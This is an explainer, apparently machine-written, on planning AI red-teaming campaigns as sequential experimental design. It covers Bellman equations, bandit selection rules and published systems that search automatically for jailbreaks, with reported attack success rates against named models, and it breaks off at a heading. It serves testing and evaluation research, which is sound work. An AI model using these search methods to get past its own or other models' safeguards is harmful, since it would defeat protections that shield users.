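# Planning a whole red-teaming campaign: non-myopic sequential design of adaptive tests for AI models

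## What does it mean to plan a red-teaming campaign as a whole?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it misbehave. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", and it reached AI through cybersecurity, where a red team imitates an attacker and tries to break into a computer system. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, testers may receive a description of what the model should not do and then prompt it repeatedly, using different strategies to elicit that behaviour. Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but cannot prove that it has none, so how much we learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how thorough the search was.

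Planning a campaign as a whole means choosing each test both for the failure it may expose and for how its result will help choose later tests.

### The parts of a campaign

The *target model* is the AI model or agent under test. A *test* is one query to the target model or one complete conversation with it. A *judge* (a person, a classifier or another language model) reads the response and decides whether it is a *failure*, meaning an instance of the unwanted behaviour. The *budget* is the number of tests, or the amount of money or tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), that the campaign may use.

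*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines these parts formally. The judge was a classifier that scored each exchange between −1 and 1 for offensiveness, and any score above zero counted as a failure. The aim was to find as many varied failures as possible within a fixed number of queries. In one experiment, the pool held a million candidate inputs and the limit was 20,000 queries, so the testers could try at most one candidate in fifty.

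*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, runs the same loop on 2026 models. One language model writes the test, a second is the target, and a third judges the response. The system stores each judged result and consults the record before it writes the next test. It runs for 1,000 rounds, or 3,200 when the cases involve tool-using agents. The measured failure rate depends on the judge. When seven models judged the same stored responses from one target model, Kimi K2.6, the share they marked as failures ranged from zero to 5.5 per cent.

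### Three ways to spend 100 tests

Suppose that a company wants to test a customer-service assistant and can afford 100 tests. A failure is a reply in which the assistant invents a company policy. The testers have three stocks of questions, each with more than 100 questions in it, and they hold these beliefs:

- Refunds: with probability 0.35 the assistant fails on every question, and otherwise on none.
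- Warranties: the same, with probability 0.2.
- Miscellany: each question has a 0.3 chance of causing a failure, and the result on one question tells the testers nothing about any other.

Real beliefs are never this tidy, but the simplification makes exact sums possible.

The testers could write down all 100 tests beforehand. The fixed list with the highest expected number of failures contains only refund questions. It produces 100 failures if the assistant has the weakness and none if it does not, for an average of 35.

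A *greedy* policy, also called *myopic*, picks the test with the best expected immediate result, given the results so far. It also starts with a refund question, because 0.35 is the highest chance of failure. If the assistant fails, the policy stays with refunds and finds 100 failures. If the assistant answers correctly, the remaining refund questions will find no failures. The policy then uses the other 99 tests on the miscellany, where the chance of failure is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the warranty questions. The expected total is 54.3 failures.

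A *non-myopic* policy also considers how a test will help later tests within the remaining budget. It starts with a refund question too, but after a correct answer it uses the second test on warranties. A warranty question is less likely to produce an immediate failure, but a failure there would reveal 98 more that the testers could collect with certainty, while a correct answer would use up only one test. The expected total rises to 63.2.

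In this example, using feedback finds about 19 more failures than the fixed list, and looking ahead as well finds about nine more. These gaps would be different under other beliefs. If every question behaved like the miscellany, all three methods would find 30 failures on average.

Feedback and lookahead are separate properties. A policy is *adaptive* if earlier results can change its next test. The greedy policy is adaptive but ignores later tests. What statisticians call *batch design* uses lookahead without feedback. The experimenter chooses all the experiments together, so that they complement one another, and then runs them as planned.

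| | Ignores later tests | Takes later tests into account |
|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | A list of individually promising tests | Batch design |
| **Feedback** | Greedy policy | Non-myopic adaptive policy |

*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of the field, compares three of these approaches in a simulated search for the source of a drifting contaminant. A mobile sensor takes four measurements, and its reward is the information gained about the source, less a penalty for movement. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the average reward was 2.856 for the batch design, 3.057 for the greedy policy and 3.435 for a policy with both feedback and lookahead. The greedy sensor tended to move toward the latest estimate of the source's position. The batch design could allow for the plume's drift but could not respond to the measurements. The problem had only four unknown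 quantities and a known physical model, so planning was much easier than it is for a language model.

Feedback does not always help either. In another of the survey's examples, the measurements depend linearly on the unknown quantity, with Gaussian noise. The experimenter's remaining uncertainty then depends on which measurements are taken but not on their results, so a batch design does as well as the best adaptive policy.

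Showing that adaptive red-teaming beats a fixed list therefore doesn't show that planning helps. Zhang and colleagues compared their adaptive system with a replay of stored benchmark prompts. The adaptive runs had higher failure rates for every target model with an available baseline, and the replay produced almost no failures on the agent cases. Even the contribution of feedback is uncertain, because a strong language model also wrote new prompts for the adaptive runs, while the replay used the old ones unchanged. The failure rates also don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the system concentrates on weaknesses once it finds them.

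### The value of a history

We need some notation to state the difference between greedy and non-myopic policies exactly. Let $x_t$ be the $t$-th test and $y_t$ its judged result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The *history* $h_t = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_t, y_t)$ is the record of all tests and results so far. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps the history to the next test. With a total budget of $N$ tests, $b = N - t$ tests remain.

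The best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*, the central equation of dynamic programming, which is a method for solving problems with many successive decisions:

$$V_b(h) = \max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,h}\big[\, g(h,x,y) + V_{b-1}(h,x,y) \,\big], \qquad V_0(h) = 0.$$

- $V_b(h)$ is the *value* of the history: the total gain that the tester can expect from the remaining $b$ tests by choosing every one of them as well as possible.
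- $g(h,x,y)$ is the immediate gain from test $x$ when its result is $y$. If the tester simply counts failures, it equals $y$.
- $V_{b-1}(h,x,y)$ is the value of the next history, which is the old one with the new test and result added and one test fewer to spend.
- $\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,h}$ is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. These come from the *belief model*, which predicts from the history how untested inputs will turn out.
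- $\max_x$ means that the tester takes the test for which this average is highest.
- $V_0(h) = 0$ means that once the budget is gone there is nothing more to gain.

A greedy policy keeps $g$ and drops the term after it. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, derive both older approaches by restricting the full problem. Greedy design ignores future rewards, and batch design chooses each $x$ without using earlier results. Neither can therefore have a higher expected total than the best policy, provided that the belief model is correct. They also allow a final reward in place of the zero, for campaigns in which only the end state counts. A greedy policy ignores that reward, so its designer has to divide it into gains for the separate steps.

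In the example, the calculation works backwards from the last test. Suppose the assistant has answered a refund question correctly, nobody has tried a warranty question, and one test remains. A miscellaneous question is worth 0.3 and a warranty question 0.2, so $V_1 = 0.3$. Now suppose two tests remain. Asking a miscellaneous question first is worth 0.3 now and 0.3 afterwards, for a total of 0.6. Asking a warranty question first is worth 0.2 now. With probability 0.2 it finds a failure, and the last test is then certain to find one too. With probability 0.8 it doesn't, and the tester uses the last test on a miscellaneous question. The last test is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, which brings the total to 0.64 and makes the warranty question the better first choice.

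The tester's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the best test differs. Huan and colleagues likewise point out that a good experimental design can depend on how many experiments are still to come. A policy for a finite campaign therefore needs both the history and the remaining budget as inputs.

Intermediate horizons are also possible. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to ask informative questions, rewarding each question for what the model learns over the next $K$ questions. Setting $K = 1$ gives the greedy objective. A larger $K$ also rewards a question that reveals little by itself but makes a better follow-up question possible.

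The tester decides what counts as gain. It can be the number of failures (the aim in the field of active search), their severity, or the expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty about some unknown quantity). The equation has the same form in each case.

This problem is usually too large to solve exactly. With a pool of 1,000 tests and two possible results for each, every step multiplies the number of possible histories by about 2,000, so 100 steps give roughly 10^330 histories. Huan and Marzouk call this exponential growth the "curse of dimensionality". The customer-service example avoids it only because the questions within each stock are interchangeable. Any policy for a realistic campaign has to approximate the value of the next history.

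### Across tests and across turns

A tester can look ahead over two horizons. The first is the sequence of tests in a campaign, as in the example. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a system for a red-teaming competition in which each attacking team had a limited number of interactions. The system first probed each defending model to learn how it behaved, then moved to a tournament stage in which its attacks counted towards the final score. The probes didn't count towards that score, but they made better choices possible later. This planning is coarse because it sets interactions aside for learning without an estimate of how much each probe will contribute.

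The other horizon spans the turns of a single conversation. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) write a Bellman equation for this case. The state is the conversation so far, the choice is the next user message, the uncertainty is in the target model's reply, and the gain is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. They discount later gains by a factor of 0.9 per turn, so a score three turns away counts for about 73 per cent of the same score now.

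The two equations look alike, but a move changes different things in each. Separate tests normally start afresh, so an earlier test changes only what the tester believes about the target model, unless the model keeps a memory between tests. Within a conversation, the model also reads the earlier turns, which can change how it responds. The framework of Huan and colleagues can represent both effects because it divides the state into a *belief state*, which holds the experimenter's knowledge, and a *physical state*, such as the present position of a mobile sensor. A half-finished conversation resembles the sensor's position, since earlier moves produced it and it limits what the next move can reach.

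A campaign has two planning horizons, the turns within a conversation and the sequence of conversations, because each complete conversation is one test. A tester can plan several turns ahead within each conversation but choose the next conversation greedily, or plan several conversations ahead but choose each turn greedily. With a fixed token budget, a deeper search within each conversation leaves fewer conversations to run. Each audit in Jao and Lampinen's main experiments uses 96 replies from the target model, so 100 such audits would use 9,600.

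### Where sequential design came from

The theory behind this kind of planning is older than AI red-teaming. In the early twentieth century, Ronald Fisher and his collaborators developed methods for designing agricultural experiments, and in 1943 Abraham Wald formally defined a design's efficiency. These designs were fixed before the first measurement. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) blamed this limitation partly on the mathematics and partly on the habit of consulting the statistician, if at all, only after the experiment was over. He studied experiments whose size and composition depend on the results as they arrive. His model problem was the two-armed bandit, in which an experimenter chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown rates of success. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) lists sequential experimentation among the research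 areas Robbins created.

In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it provides, which became the basis of Bayesian experimental design. The experimenter states prior beliefs as probabilities, uses a model to simulate the results of each candidate experiment, and picks the one with the highest expected benefit. The usual adaptive version repeats this one experiment at a time. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) call this "subtly sub-optimal" because it is greedy. They credit Huan and Marzouk with the idea of learning a policy instead. Earlier attempts at full planning mostly dealt with problems in which designs or results could take only a few values.

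A red-teaming campaign fits this form closely because the tester controls the input, cannot be sure of the result, has a limited number of attempts and sees each result in time to act on it. The calculation that optimal design requires is worthwhile when each test involves a long agent run or an expert judge. When queries and judgements cost almost nothing, a tester may do better to run more of them instead.

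The fit is looser for the belief model. In the contaminant search, physics determines how the measurements depend on the source. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model's failures depend on its inputs, so the tester has to estimate the relation from text and the judge's verdicts. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian design works only as well as its model matches the process that generates the data, and that heuristics can be better when an accurate model is unavailable.

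## How do present adaptive red-teaming systems choose the next test?

Most adaptive red-teaming systems repeat a cycle in which they draw or write some candidates, score each one from the history of earlier tests, run the highest-scoring one and add the judged result to the history. They differ in what a candidate is (a finished prompt, an instruction to another language model, a style or a topic) and in how the score treats uncertainty. Most of their rules for choosing tests come from older work on Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest value of a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate, and on bandit problems like the one Robbins posed in 1952.

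A non-myopic rule would also take account of the number of tests left and of what each result will teach.

### Expected improvement over a fixed pool

The selection rule in Bayesian red teaming (Lee et al., 2023) is a clear example of the Bayesian approach, although the chatbots the system tested are obsolete. The system converts every input in its pool to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It tests a random sample of the inputs and fits a *Gaussian process* to the judge's scores. This belief model (called a "surrogate model" in Bayesian optimisation) gives each untested input a predicted score and a standard deviation. Inputs with similar embeddings get similar predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the inputs already tested.

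The system then looks for the inputs with the highest *expected improvement*:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - \lambda\, g(x) - L^{+},\; 0)\big].$$

- $f(x)$ is the judge's score for the response to input $x$. A score above zero is a failure.
- $g(x)$ measures how much the wording of the failures found so far would overlap if $x$ joined them. The measure is called Self-BLEU, and a lower value means more variety.
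- $\lambda$ is the weight on variety. The system adjusts it during the campaign to keep the overlap within a set limit.
- $L^{+}$ is the best value so far, with every failing score lowered to zero before the comparison. A new candidate therefore doesn't have to beat the most offensive response already found.

Expected improvement can favour an input that is less likely to produce a failure. For example, with no variety term and $L^{+}$ set to zero, the model might predict a score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for one input (an 84 per cent chance of failure) and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 for another (a 40 per cent chance). The expected improvements are 0.054 and 0.115, so the system runs the second input. Its expected improvement is higher because its response could be much more offensive, and that gain would come from this test itself. Although expected improvement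 often picks uncertain inputs, it is a greedy rule, because the formula does not include what the result would teach about other inputs or how many tests are left.

On the pool of a million inputs, 0.8 per cent of randomly selected tests produced failures, compared with 10.3 per cent of those selected by the Gaussian process, whose failures also overlapped slightly less in wording. But much of this gain did not require feedback. Lee and colleagues sorted the inputs by offensiveness and ran the top 20,000 as a fixed list, and 7.8 per cent produced failures. An adaptive version with the same information about the inputs reached 12.4 per cent. On a pool of ordinary chat lines, the fixed list and the adaptive version tied at 4.8 per cent, and on a pool of deliberately provocative dialogue they reached 57.2 and 57.5 per cent. Another variant that could also replace words in the inputs reached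 41.2 per cent on the large pool, but better selection explains only part of that increase because the variant searched a much larger space.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a bandit rule that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. *RedTWIZ* describes the simplest form of Thompson sampling. The system treats each attack strategy as an option and keeps a probability distribution over that strategy's success rate.

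Suppose there are two styles of question, A and B. Before any tests, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each style, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). Each failure adds one to the first number, and each acceptable response adds one to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If A has produced three failures in four tests, its distribution is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. B is untested, so its mean is still 0.5.

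A greedy policy would choose A. Thompson sampling draws a random failure rate from each style's distribution and tests the style with the higher draw. Here B has the higher draw one time in three. If the system tests B and finds a failure, B's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1) and the chance of choosing B next rises to 52 per cent. If the response is acceptable, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Exploration fades as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

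### Sampling from millions of combinations

With two styles, the system can keep a separate record for each. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, apply Thompson sampling to a space in which it will never try most options even once. They start from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 techniques for presenting them, which an earlier system, WildTeaming, had collected from the internet and combined at random. Pairing one request with one technique gives about 670 million combinations. Each test proceeds as follows:

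1. The system draws 500 combinations at random.
2. It converts each request and each technique to an embedding of ten numbers and joins the two lists.
3. A small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. The system draws a random score for each combination from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and selects the highest.
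5. An attacker model writes a prompt from the selected combination, the target model responds, and a judge marks the response as a failure or not.
6. The system updates the network. If the test succeeded, it blocks that exact combination from later use.

Because of the block, the system can't collect the same success twice. It has to learn which kinds of combination work.

The uncertainty in step 3 depends on how much earlier tests have already involved the weights that matter for this candidate. With the simplification that Zymet and colleagues use, the variance is

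$$\sigma^2(x) = \sum_j g_j^2 \,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + S_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the sensitivity of the prediction to weight $j$ and $S_j$ is the sum of the squared sensitivities from earlier tests. Before the first test every $S_j$ is zero and $\lambda$ cancels out. Once $S_j$ reaches 1, that weight's contribution has fallen to a half if $\lambda = 1$, but to about one per cent if $\lambda = 0.01$. The tester's choice of $\lambda$ therefore decides how soon exploration dies away. It is a fixed setting, and the formula contains the tests already run but not the tests remaining.

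Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 tests per campaign with an exploratory setting ($\lambda = 1$) and an aggressive one ($\lambda = 0.1$ for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models). The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the number of different requests among the successes.

| Target model | Random combination | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
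| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

The aggressive setting found the most successful attacks, but they were more alike than those from the other settings. On Llama-3-70B, its 4,500 successful attacks came from 1,052 requests, about four per request, while random combination had almost as many different requests as successful attacks. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of successful requests, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.146 for random combination, 0.152 for the exploratory setting and 0.240 for the aggressive one. On Mistral-7B, the aggressive setting's average rose from 0.147 early in the campaign to 0.332 at the end, as the system concentrated on areas where attacks had succeeded.

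Part of the gain did not depend on feedback from the model under test. A network trained aggressively on Mistral-7B and then used on Llama-3-70B without further learning had a success rate of 25.4 per cent, nearly three times the random rate but well below the 45.0 per cent that the system reached by learning on Llama-3-70B itself. The choice of exploration rule seems to have mattered less than the size of $\lambda$ and the quality of the embeddings. When Zymet and colleagues replaced Thompson sampling with another bandit rule, the success rate late in the campaign was about 75 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the most aggressive Thompson setting.

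### Choosing a strategy or a style

The replacement rule was *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, which red-teaming systems use more often than any other bandit rule. It gives option $i$ the score

$$\hat\mu_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's observed success rate, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tests so far and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Options with few tests get a larger bonus. A simpler alternative, *ε-greedy*, takes the option with the best record most of the time and a random one with probability ε.

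*RedTWIZ* compared these rules on its seven attack strategies. Each simulated campaign ran 200 probes spread evenly over the strategies, then 200 tests chosen by the rule being compared.

| Target model | Equal turns | ε-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

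Feedback helped most on Claude, where the strategies that worked were harder to find. The differences among the three adaptive rules are harder to interpret, because with 200 tests per rule, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points. The team chose UCB for the competition because it spread its tests more widely. Against Llama, Thompson sampling had given 121 of its 200 tests to one strategy and none to two others.

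The same rule, UCB, did poorly one level down, where the system chooses a topic for the conversation. *RedTWIZ* keeps a separate record of ten topics for each of five strategies, so a small number of tests has to cover about fifty options. UCB spread the tests almost evenly across these options and had little chance to use what it learned. ε-greedy settled on productive topics sooner and reached 87.5 per cent, the highest rate in that comparison. The right amount of exploration depends on the number of tests per option, and UCB cannot adjust to that. The team therefore chose a different rule for each level after trial runs.

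In *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025), the options are ten styles of prompt. A separate small add-on to a language model, trained in advance by reinforcement learning, writes the prompts in each style. At test time UCB or ε-greedy picks the style from the judged responses. Ziakas and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on Llama 3.1 8B, counting how often the first attempt at a harmful instruction succeeded:

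| | Styles chosen uniformly | Styles chosen by bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained prompt writer | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained prompt writers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Adaptive selection raised the success rate by 12 percentage points when the prompt writer was untrained, but by only three after training had improved it, which is three more successes on the test set of 104 instructions. Better prompt writing alone provided most of the full system's advantage over the baseline.

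Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose each model's weaknesses, but in their results those choices depend on the bandit's selection rule. On GPT-3.5-turbo, UCB used one style most often, in 35 per cent of tests, while ε-greedy used a different style in 71 per cent. The two rules also favoured different styles on GPT-4o. A rule that settles early on one style may have done so because that style happened to succeed in early tests, in which case its allocation of tests is a poor measure of where the model is weakest.

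### Tree search and language-model planners

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games, to find questions that a model answers wrongly. It uses only questions whose answers it can check. The system keeps a broad tree, where each new question should concern a topic unlike those already covered, and a local tree, where each new question is a close variant of an earlier one. For every test, it uses UCB to choose a tree and again at each branch to reach an earlier question. A language model writes a new question from that one, the target model answers it, and the system updates the test and failure counts along the path.

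In *PROBELLM*, every "simulation" sends a real question to the target model and uses up a test. A game-playing program's simulations are lookahead: it simulates many continuations before each move, which uses only computing time. *PROBELLM*'s tree is a record of where earlier tests found failures, and its depth is the number of times the system has derived one question from another. The algorithm uses the budget only to decide when to stop.

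Huang and colleagues do write down an objective for the whole campaign. If $K$ is the number of different kinds of failure found and $n_k$ the number of examples of kind $k$, the system should maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(n_k, m)$$

by the end of the budget. The cap $m$ means that further examples of a well-documented kind add nothing. This is an objective for a non-myopic policy, because the value of a test depends on what the others find. The paper calls it difficult to optimise directly and uses it to guide the design of the heuristics. The rule that actually selects a question looks only at past failure rates and counts.

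Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 90 per cent of the questions that *PROBELLM* derived from a set of programming problems. For two earlier adaptive methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, the rates were 46 and 38 per cent. On general-knowledge questions, the rates were 86 per cent for *PROBELLM*, 67 for AutoDetect and 46 for PAIR. These methods write their questions differently, and PAIR is designed to refine individual prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tree.

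*Evaluation-as-Search*, by Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), lets a language model choose the next tests, much as CART does. The system tests assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. A planner model reads the earlier questions, their scores and a table of UCB scores for different kinds of reasoning, such as remembering who said what or listing every item in a category. The planner then proposes ten directions for the next round. It can explore a new kind of reasoning, try a productive kind on another part of the transcript, or abandon an unproductive one. A second model writes the questions. A judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, and a rating of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. A campaign has 20 rounds, for a total of 200 tests.

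Khairy and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system on five transcripts, with three runs for each:

| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.1% |
| One question at a time instead of ten | 6.5% |
| Without the UCB table | 6.2% |
| Fixed list of 200 questions | 4.5% |
| Random choice of reasoning type | 2.9% |

The full system found 2.5 times as many failures per test as random choice, about 14 in 200 tests instead of 6. The advantage grew from nothing in the first round to a factor of 3.5 by the fifteenth, which suggests that the planner was learning from the results. Some of the advantage didn't depend on feedback. The fixed list used none and still beat random choice, so a language model's initial estimates of which questions are hard are useful by themselves. Removing the UCB table lowered the rate by 0.9 points, which is small enough to be chance.

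This planner comes closest to full planning because it carries written reflections from one round to the next and could in principle reason about what a test will make possible. But Khairy and colleagues do not list the number of rounds left among its inputs, and their experiments do not distinguish planning ahead from learning from earlier rounds.

### Why exploration is not planning

| System | How it explores | Where the budget enters |
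|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Random first tests, then expected improvement | Stopping point |
| Zymet and colleagues | Thompson sampling | Stopping point |
| *RedTWIZ* | Probing stage, then UCB and ε-greedy | Length of each stage |
| Ziakas and colleagues | UCB or ε-greedy | Stopping point |
| Huang and colleagues | UCB in two trees | Stopping point |
| Khairy and colleagues | Language-model planner with UCB scores | Stopping point |

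All these systems sometimes run a test that does not look like the best immediate choice. A planner does too, but its reason depends on the tests still to come. In the example of styles A and B, suppose a long record has established that A's failure rate is two-thirds, while B is still untested. A test of B is expected to find half a failure, compared with two-thirds for A, so trying B once loses a sixth of a failure on average. The tester recovers that loss only if B proves better and enough tests remain to exploit it. An exact calculation, working backwards with the Bellman equation, shows that the tester should try B if eight or more tests remain and otherwise stay with A.

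Thompson sampling tries B with probability one-third in either case. That probability is the same on the last test of a campaign, when the result can't guide any later test, as it is with 1,000 tests left. UCB normally tries every untested option first, even on the last test. A tester can reduce $\lambda$, $c$ or ε for a short campaign, but that means guessing in advance how much exploration will help.

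Exploration rules also do not account for how widely a result will be useful. Suppose two untested questions have the same uncertainty and the same 20 per cent chance of causing a failure, but one has 50 close variants in the pool and the other has none. Expected improvement scores them equally, and Thompson sampling gives them the same chance of a high draw. With many tests left, a planner would prefer the question with variants, because a failure there would suggest that the 50 variants are also worth testing. The belief models of Lee and of Zymet share information among similar inputs, so they would use such a failure after it happened, but the selection rule does not count that benefit in advance.

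Bandit rules do have mathematical guarantees, but these mostly concern long campaigns. Huang and colleagues cite a standard result for UCB. If one option's success rate is lower than the best by $\Delta$, then in $n$ tests the rule will choose it on average at most

$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

times. The share of tests wasted on it therefore approaches zero as $n$ grows. Their experiments used 100 tests for each set of questions. With $n = 100$ and a gap of 0.3, the limit is about 414 tests, four times the length of the whole campaign. At this scale the guarantee rules nothing out. Ziakas and colleagues likewise warn that under a tight budget their bandit may not settle on the best style before the tests run out.

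### What a win over random testing can show

The usual baselines are random selection, equal turns and fixed lists, none of which uses feedback. A greedy policy can beat them by a wide margin without lookahead, as it did in the customer-service example. The jump from 8.8 to 45.0 per cent on Llama-3-70B is strong evidence that learning from results helps over 10,000 tests, but it does not show whether a policy that also considered the remaining budget would have found more.

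Comparisons between adaptive rules come closer to showing whether planning ahead helps, but so far they have tested one form of exploration against another. A direct experiment would keep the belief model, candidates, prompt writer, judge and budget the same and change only the score, from the expected result of the next test to the expected total over all remaining tests. It would need to be repeated at several budgets, because the two scores agree on the last test and can differ more when many tests remain. None of the papers on these six systems reports such an experiment.

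## What is the campaign looking for when only a judge can recognise a failure?

The tester must define the gain from each test in the Bellman equation. One option is to count failures, but the policy receives only verdicts from a judge that makes mistakes, and the number of failures may not be what the tester needs to know. The definition matters even more with lookahead, because a planner gives up immediate gain for more gain later.

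### Two meanings of "implicit"

Failures are implicit when testers cannot list or describe them in advance and learn of each one only from a judge's verdict. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion, which would classify every response correctly, from the judge that stands in for it. Testers want to know which responses fail the true criterion, but they see only the judge's verdicts. A planner therefore has no definition of failure to check an untested input against, and no count of the kinds of failure to show whether it has found them all.

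The target model's behaviour is implicit in another sense. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce many different responses. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, define the probability that input $x$ leads to a given behaviour. For failures, it is

$$\theta(x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, J(r),$$

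where $r$ runs over every possible response, $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability of that response, and $J(r)$ is 1 if the judge marks it as a failure and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can calculate the sum. A tester can only sample some responses and count.

The planner therefore has no *likelihood*, a formula for the probability of each result under each hypothesis about the target model. Likelihood-free design methods use simulated results instead, while most red-teaming systems model the verdicts directly. Modelling verdicts is easy for a single input, where each verdict updates a Beta distribution, as in the example of styles A and B. Inferring what a failure on one input implies about a different input is much harder, and the belief model has to rely on similarities between texts or on results from other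 models.

Because responses are random, one acceptable response to an input also does not rule out failures on that input. Longjohn and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests, and it refused 98 of them when its responses were deterministic. After 50 random responses to each request, the most likely number of requests that the model would refuse more than 95 per cent of the time was 94. It would fail to refuse the other six at least 5 per cent of the time, but a single deterministic response to each had exposed only two of them.

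### Five possible goals

Let $y_t$ be 1 if test $t$ produces a failure and 0 otherwise, $p_t$ the probability of that failure, $z_t$ the severity of the response, and $m_c$ the number of failures of kind $c$ found so far.

| Goal | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Number of failures | $\sum_t y_t$ |
| Variety | $\sum_c \log(1 + m_c)$ |
| At least one failure | $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$, if the tests are independent |
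| Peak severity | $\max_t z_t$ |
| Estimate of the failure rate | Reduction in uncertainty about $S = \sum_x w(x)\,\theta(x)$ |

In the last row, $w(x)$ is the share of ordinary use that consists of input $x$, so $S$ is how often the model fails in practice.

The formula for variety comes from *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2023). The first failure of a kind adds 0.69 to the score, the second 0.41 and the hundredth about 0.01. A hundred failures score 4.6 if they are all of one kind and 24.0 if they are spread evenly across ten kinds. *PROBELLM*'s cap on the number of useful examples per kind served the same purpose.

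These goals can rank the same tests differently. Suppose that the customer-service campaign has one test left and has found nine refund failures, all with a severity of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. For each topic, the assistant fails on every question or on none, and the topics are independent. The testers can ask about:

- Refunds: certain to fail again, severity 2, 20 per cent of customers' questions.
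- Warranties: 0.4 chance of failure, severity 2, 10 per cent of questions.
- Legal rights: 0.1 chance of failure, severity 5, 5 per cent of questions.
- Deliveries: 0.2 chance of failure, severity 1, 65 per cent of questions.

| Last question | Expected failures | Expected gain in variety | Expected rise in peak severity | Share of variance in failure rate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
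| Warranties | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0 | 3% |
| Legal rights | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Deliveries | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | 96% |

Each column has a different winner. A tester who needed only one failure would already have stopped.

At the start of a campaign, the goal of finding at least one failure can also conflict with the goal of finding many. In the earlier three-stock example, two refund questions produced 0.7 failures on average and two miscellaneous questions produced 0.6. But either both refund questions produce a failure or neither does, so the refund pair has a 0.35 chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 0.51 for the miscellaneous pair.

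Published success rates often mix these goals. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. With a one per cent chance per attempt, 392 attempts give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one attack method and 31 per cent for another. The first method in effect got 392 attempts at each request and the second got one, so the gap does not show which method is better.

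Nguyen and Garnett measured how much a search loses by planning for the wrong goal. Their policies had 500 tests to find active compounds of nine kinds among more than 100,000 candidates. A non-myopic policy that maximised the count found 415 on average, while one that maximised variety found 269. On the variety score, however, the first reached only 13.8 and the second 23.4. A greedy policy that aimed for variety scored 19.1, so for a chemist who wanted variety, looking ahead to maximise the count was worse than pursuing variety without looking ahead.

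The formula assumes that the searcher knows the kinds of failure in advance, which is rarely true when failures are specified implicitly. When the kinds are unknown, the judge or a clustering program has to sort the failures into kinds. If it splits one weakness into ten kinds, the formula will reward the searcher for finding the same weakness repeatedly.

### When the judge is wrong

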